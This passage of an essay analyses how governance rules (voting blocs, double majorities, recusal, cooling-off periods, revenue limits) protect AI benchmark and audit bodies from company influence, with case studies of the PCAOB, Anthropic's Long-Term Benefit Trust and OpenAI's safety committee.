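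Board votes also have legal force. OpenAI's four directors removed Altman against the wishes of the company's largest investor and almost all its staff. Their opponents got the decision reversed, but had to negotiate with them to do it. The employees' letter also demanded that the board resign, and suggested Bret Taylor, who became chair, and Will Hurd as new directors. The employees would have had no reason to use their bargaining power to change who held the seats if seats didn't matter.

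How much a ban on company directors achieves depends on how an organisation gets its resources. Suppose a benchmark has 20 funders that each provide 5% of its budget, and its nine directors often split five to four. A company that provides 5% can't sway the board by threatening to withdraw its money, but a director from that company could decide a close vote, so the ban would make a difference. If one company instead provides 60% of the money, or controls access to the only models worth testing, the independent directors will have to consider how it would react to their decisions, even if it has no seat. A benchmark that relies on one company for most of its money would gain more independence by finding a second large funder than by keeping that company off its board.

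## Rules that protect independence when seats are shared

Suppose a benchmark organisation has nine directors. Three work for companies that supply its data, six are independent, and a motion needs five votes to pass. If the three company directors always vote together, they can decide most close votes with only a third of the seats.

### What three votes can do

One way to measure a voter's power is to count how often the result would change if that voter switched sides. The American lawyer John Banzhaf used this method in 1965 to show that three of the six members of a county board on Long Island had votes that could never change a result.

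Treat the three company directors as a single voter, the bloc, with three votes. Suppose the bloc and each independent director vote yes or no at random, as if tossing a coin. The six independents can vote in 2⁶ = 64 ways. The bloc decides the outcome when two, three or four of them vote yes, because the motion then passes with the bloc's votes and fails without them. There are 15 ways to get two yes votes from six people, 20 ways to get three and 15 ways to get four:

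15 + 20 + 15 = 50 of 64, or 78%

An independent director's vote decides the outcome only when exactly four of the other eight directors vote yes. This happens if the bloc and exactly one of the other five independents vote yes, or if the bloc votes no and exactly four of those independents vote yes. Each can happen in 5 ways. The bloc and the five independents can vote in 64 ways, so an independent decides the outcome in 10 of 64 cases, or 16%. If all nine directors voted separately, each would decide the outcome when the other eight split four to four, which happens in 70 of 256 cases, or 27%.

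Under a double majority, a motion also needs yes votes from four of the six independents. The bloc then decides the outcome only when exactly four independents vote yes, which happens in 15 of 64 cases. The motion fails with fewer than four and passes with five or six, however the bloc votes. Each independent also decides the outcome in 15 cases. In 10 of them, the bloc and exactly three of the other five independents vote yes. In the other 5, the bloc votes no and exactly four of the other five independents vote yes.

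| Rule | Company directors | Each independent |
|---|---|---|
| Five of nine votes, everyone votes separately | 27% each | 27% |
| Five of nine votes, companies vote as a bloc | 78% for the bloc | 16% |
| Double majority, companies vote as a bloc | 23% for the bloc | 23% |

The double majority makes it harder for the bloc to pass a motion, but no harder for it to block one. Suppose the bloc opposes a motion to publish a failing grade. Five of the six independents must vote yes under either rule, which happens in only 7 of 64 cases, or 11%. If the staff instead publish every grade automatically unless the board votes for a delay, the bloc needs two independents to win that vote under the ordinary rule, and gets them 89% of the time. Under a double majority it needs four, and gets them 34% of the time. A benchmark that adopts a double majority should therefore make publication the default.

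Real directors don't vote at random. If two independents always defer to the company engineers on technical questions, the engineers have five votes and win every time. Even under a double-majority rule, they then need only two of the other four independents, and would get them 69% of the time if those four voted at random. On the other hand, a hospital and a chatbot company may disagree often enough that they never form a bloc, and six independents who agree with each other can outvote any three directors. The percentages measure how much power the rules give directors in a divided vote. They are of little use for a board that usually agrees, or for matters that never reach a vote.

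### Recusal and limits on seats

Recusal would remove the bloc of three company directors from some votes, but its effect depends on how the rules count recused directors. If a motion still needs five votes, recusal has the same effect as voting no. If it needs only a majority of those voting, four of the six independents can pass it, provided enough of them attend to form a quorum.

Companies can also do each other favours. For example, the director from company A might step out while the board discusses A's grade, and the directors from B and C might vote to recheck it, expecting the same favour next month. A stricter rule would treat directors as conflicted about competitors' grades too. All three would then miss every discussion of grades, so it would be simpler to give those decisions to a committee of independent members and invite the engineers to answer questions.

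A cap on company seats limits the size of the companies' bloc. On a nine-seat board with the ordinary majority rule, if the other directors vote at random, one company director decides 27% of votes, a bloc of two decides 55%, three 78% and four 94%. Cutting the companies from three seats to two therefore reduces their influence more than the loss of one vote suggests. It is harder to decide whom the cap should cover. A cap of one seat per company would allow directors from five AI developers, who would all prefer an easy test, so the cap should apply to developers as a group. It would still miss a professor who owns shares in one of them unless the rules define an interest broadly.

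### Choosing directors and replacing them

An independent nominating committee can reduce a company's control over its own seat by choosing among the candidates the company proposes. This works less well if the company proposes only one candidate, such as its head of policy. A nominating committee also doesn't settle the question of who chooses the committee's own members.

Fixed terms protect directors after their appointment. A single six-year term removes a director's incentive to please whoever would decide on a second. If two terms end each year or so, nobody can replace most of the board at once. However, the organisation may be stuck for years with a director who is lazy or whose knowledge is out of date.

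Cooling-off periods address conflicts of interest that arise from people's previous jobs and the ones they hope to get next. American law, for instance, bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or chief financial officer worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for AI auditors, but this conflicts with their aim of quickly increasing the supply of auditors without a loss of quality.

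Suppose 100 people are competent to lead an audit of a frontier model. Sixty work for AI developers, and another 25 left one within the past four years, 10 of them in the past year. A rule barring anyone who worked for a developer in the past year would leave 30 people eligible, and a four-year rule would leave 15. AI companies pay many of their researchers partly in shares, so a ban on shareholders could remove several of those 15.

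An organisation could let shareholders become directors or auditors if they sell their shares, though shares in an unlisted company can be hard to sell. It could also require less expertise of each person. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors without enough expertise could subcontract work or form consortia, and they propose an accreditation programme with endorsements for specialities. A specialist in biological weapons who has never worked for a developer could then examine one part of a model's safeguards without understanding how the developer trained the model.

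### Money, registers and publication

Limiting the share of an auditor's revenue that comes from any one client makes losing that client less damaging. The international code of ethics for accountants treats a listed client as a threat to independence if it supplies more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years running. If this continues for five years, the firm must normally resign. Britain generally sets the limit at 10% for listed clients and 15% for others.

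These limits would be hard to meet in AI. An auditor that works only for the six companies that signed the White House accord would get at least one-sixth of its income, or 16.7%, from its largest client. To meet a 15% limit, it would need to earn at least 10% of its income elsewhere, and to meet a 10% limit, at least 40%. A new auditor with one client would break either limit, so the limits would have to tighten over several years or apply to a pool of auditors. The limits also don't cover other kinds of dependence, such as free access to models.

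A public register of interests is a cheap way to let outsiders check who has ties to whom. A journalist could see, for example, that the director who asked for a delay owns shares in the company with the worst score. But disclosure can make advice more biased. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. A register is therefore more useful alongside recusal than as a substitute for it.

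When staff control publication, directors don't decide what happens to individual results. The board approves a policy in advance, such as giving each company ten working days to report factual errors before the staff publish. The director who wanted a month to recheck the questions could report the suspected mistake, as any company can, and the staff would decide whether it was real. The evaluators' standard AEF-1 gives evaluators similar control over their analysis and writing.

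The board still hires and fires the chief executive, who may learn to avoid findings that upset three directors. A good companion rule would let only the independent directors dismiss the chief executive, or at least require a double majority.

### The US audit oversight board

Accounting had to settle similar questions after Enron collapsed. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects, disciplines and sets standards for the firms that audit listed companies. Accountants know the work best, but they had largely supervised themselves until then, and Congress no longer trusted them to do so alone.

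The Act requires exactly two of the PCAOB's five members to be current or former certified public accountants. The other three must never have been certified. An accountant can chair the board only after at least five years away from practice. Members work full time and can't take money from an accounting firm, apart from fixed retirement payments. These rules guarantee some expertise while keeping the accountants in a minority. Even so, if the two always voted together and the other three voted at random, the pair would decide the outcome in 6 of the 8 ways the others could vote, or 75% of the time, almost as often as the three company directors on the benchmark's board.

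The limit on accountants still applies. In August 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which appoints the members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), sought candidates for a term ending in October 2031. Only people who have never been certified public accountants were eligible, according to the announcement quoted in *SEC Launches Process to Appoint New PCAOB Board Members* (Ervine, 2026). This implies that accountants already held both of their places.

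Members' terms have given them much less protection. They run for five years, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the SEC must be able to remove members without showing good cause. *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift* (Ho, 2026) reports that the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, pushed out the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, in July 2025. The SEC's *Statement on Commencement of Appointment Process* (2025) then invited applications for all five seats. In January 2026 the SEC named Demetrios Logothetis, a retired partner of the accounting firm EY, as chair. CFO Brew's *SEC chair taps four new PCAOB members* (2026) reports that the new members also replaced two whose terms ran until October 2026 and October 2027.

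Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the PCAOB. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The two-of-five rule would suit such a body well, with the limit applied to former employees of AI developers instead of accountants. But the limit would not keep the body independent if a government hostile to strict audits could replace all five members within a few months.

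### Directors shared by competitors

Section 8 of the Clayton Act of 1914, an American antitrust law, also limits how many boards an expert can join. It forbids the same person from being a director or senior officer of two competing corporations, because a shared director could pass on secrets or help the companies avoid competing. The rule applies only to companies with more than about $54 million in capital and retained profits (as of 2026), and there are exceptions when the companies' competing sales are small.

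The law doesn't require proof that a shared director did any harm. The usual remedy is mild, since the director only has to leave one of the boards. A director whose companies begin to compete after the appointment has a year to leave. Enforcers also apply the ban on shared directors to a company that sends two different employees to the boards of two competitors. In January 2025 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission told the court hearing Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that board observers could raise the same concerns as directors.

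The rule against competitors sharing directors makes the shortage of experts worse. If two of the six companies that signed the White House accord compete, their new board committees can't share a director, even one who understands AI safety well. If all six competed with each other and each committee needed two specialists, the companies would have to find twelve different people.

Section 8 doesn't stop employees of three rival developers from sitting together on a benchmark's board, where they might learn about each other's unreleased models. The general ban on agreements that restrain competition still applies to them, so launch plans and unpublished scores should stay out of the board's papers.

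### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026 with a structure that separates money from votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus, describes five classes of share:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and others | One vote per share, and a claim on profits |
| N | Mainly business partners | A claim on profits but no vote, except where the law requires one |
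| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on a few specified matters |
| F | A company belonging to seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that the company's legal form, a public benefit corporation, lets directors balance profit against the public interest but leaves them accountable only to shareholders. The trust is supposed to add accountability beyond shareholders. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original design, in which the trust would first elect one of five directors and later three. It now elects four of seven.

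Anthropic has withheld voting rights from its commercial partners. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4% after the listing, and that both hold Class N shares. Both companies also supply Anthropic with computing power, and suppliers' contracts give them rights over when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner adds that the existence of these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

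The founders have much more power than the suppliers. Their 50.1% outvotes all the Class A shares, so they choose the other three directors. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) points out that any four of the seven founders can decide how their special share votes. If all seven voted at random, each founder's vote would be decisive in 20 of the 64 ways the other six could vote, or 31%, and public shareholders' votes would never be decisive. The public's votes matter only if the founders fail to reach a majority, because the founders' votes then follow the split among Class A shares. The special share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in the company for 90 days, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

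The trust's four directors can outvote the founders' three if all four seats are filled and the four agree. But in October, one of the trust's seats had been empty since May. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) worked out from the charter then in force that the board had three directors from the trust and three others, and that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie if he had no conflict of interest. The vacancy had therefore left the trust's directors without a majority. A rule barring the board from major decisions while a trust seat was empty would have protected against this, but it would also have let the trustees block those decisions by failing to appoint anyone.

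Appointments to the trust itself are another weak point. Zinner reports that the trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after giving notice to the board's nominating committee. Their terms last one year, and they can renew them without limit. A trustee who often disagrees with the others may thus need their support every year to stay. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee board nominations, but the trust's power over the board exempts Anthropic from this rule. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

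Of the four current trustees, one runs a global health charity, one runs a national security think tank, one chaired the Federal Reserve and one studies astrophysics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks these backgrounds make the trust look like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Their experience may be enough if their job is to choose capable directors, but they would need outside advice to judge whether those directors had understood a safety report.

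It's also unclear how the trust would stop a dangerous release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise and replace directors, but replacing directors may take longer than a launch. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, says he has seen no explicit requirement to leave such a decision to the board. The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust chose Narasimhan and apparently Liddell.

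Commentators disagree about how secure the trust is. loops found nothing in the charter in force in early October that would let shareholders take away the trust's special share without the trust's consent, but suspected that the unpublished trust agreement contained a way to do so. Mowshowitz read the later prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker says that changing the structure would take substantial agreement from several groups. If Mowshowitz is right, the trust is a strong check on outside investors but a weaker one on the people who run the company.

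### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's structure gives one committee more direct power over releases. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object if OpenAI accepted certain conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, records California's conditions.

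The foundation owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove all its directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety measures and halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that the deal envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee.

Another condition requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security. Not for Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed the restructuring, calls this the most important of the 20 concessions that the attorneys general won. Anthropic's directors have a looser duty, since they must balance shareholders' interests against those of the public. OpenAI's directors could still disagree about which decisions concern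 safety, and one who wants an early launch could describe the date as a commercial matter.

The main weakness is that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so if they used their power to dismiss the company's directors, they would be dismissing some of themselves. Ellen Aprill, a charity law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it would be hard for these directors not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation also has a financial interest through its stake in the company. If a delayed release reduced the company's value by $10 billion, the foundation's shares would lose $2.6 billion, which it could otherwise have spent on charitable work.

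Delaware's conditions reduce the overlap slightly. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two foundation directors, including the chair of the safety committee, had to be off the company's board within a year. The chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined that board and the committee in September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. Together, Kolter and Christiano meet the minimum.

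Christiano also attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. This is a better use of an observer's seat than Microsoft's was, because Christiano can hear the company's plans at board meetings and vote on safety in separate meetings, without owing the company a director's duties. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, so the appointment would satisfy even a four-year cooling-off rule. A public register could show whether either of the two has shares in an AI company.

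Christiano seems unlikely to defer to the company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. Christiano also wrote that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify. The committee gives outsiders little evidence to judge by, because OpenAI doesn't have to publish much about how it governs itself.

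The committee's power also depends on what happens if it does not act. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, a group of staff assesses each model, and chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe to release. The committee can step in, but if it is slow, divided or poorly informed, the release goes ahead. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) nevertheless considered the final deal a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal.

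OpenAI could instead require the committee to approve the riskiest releases in advance, by a majority of all its members and a majority of those who sit only on the foundation's board. Only Kolter and Christiano are in that second group, so a majority would require both, and either could block a release alone. Adding a third such member would remove this individual veto, but OpenAI would have to find another qualified person with no seat at a competitor.
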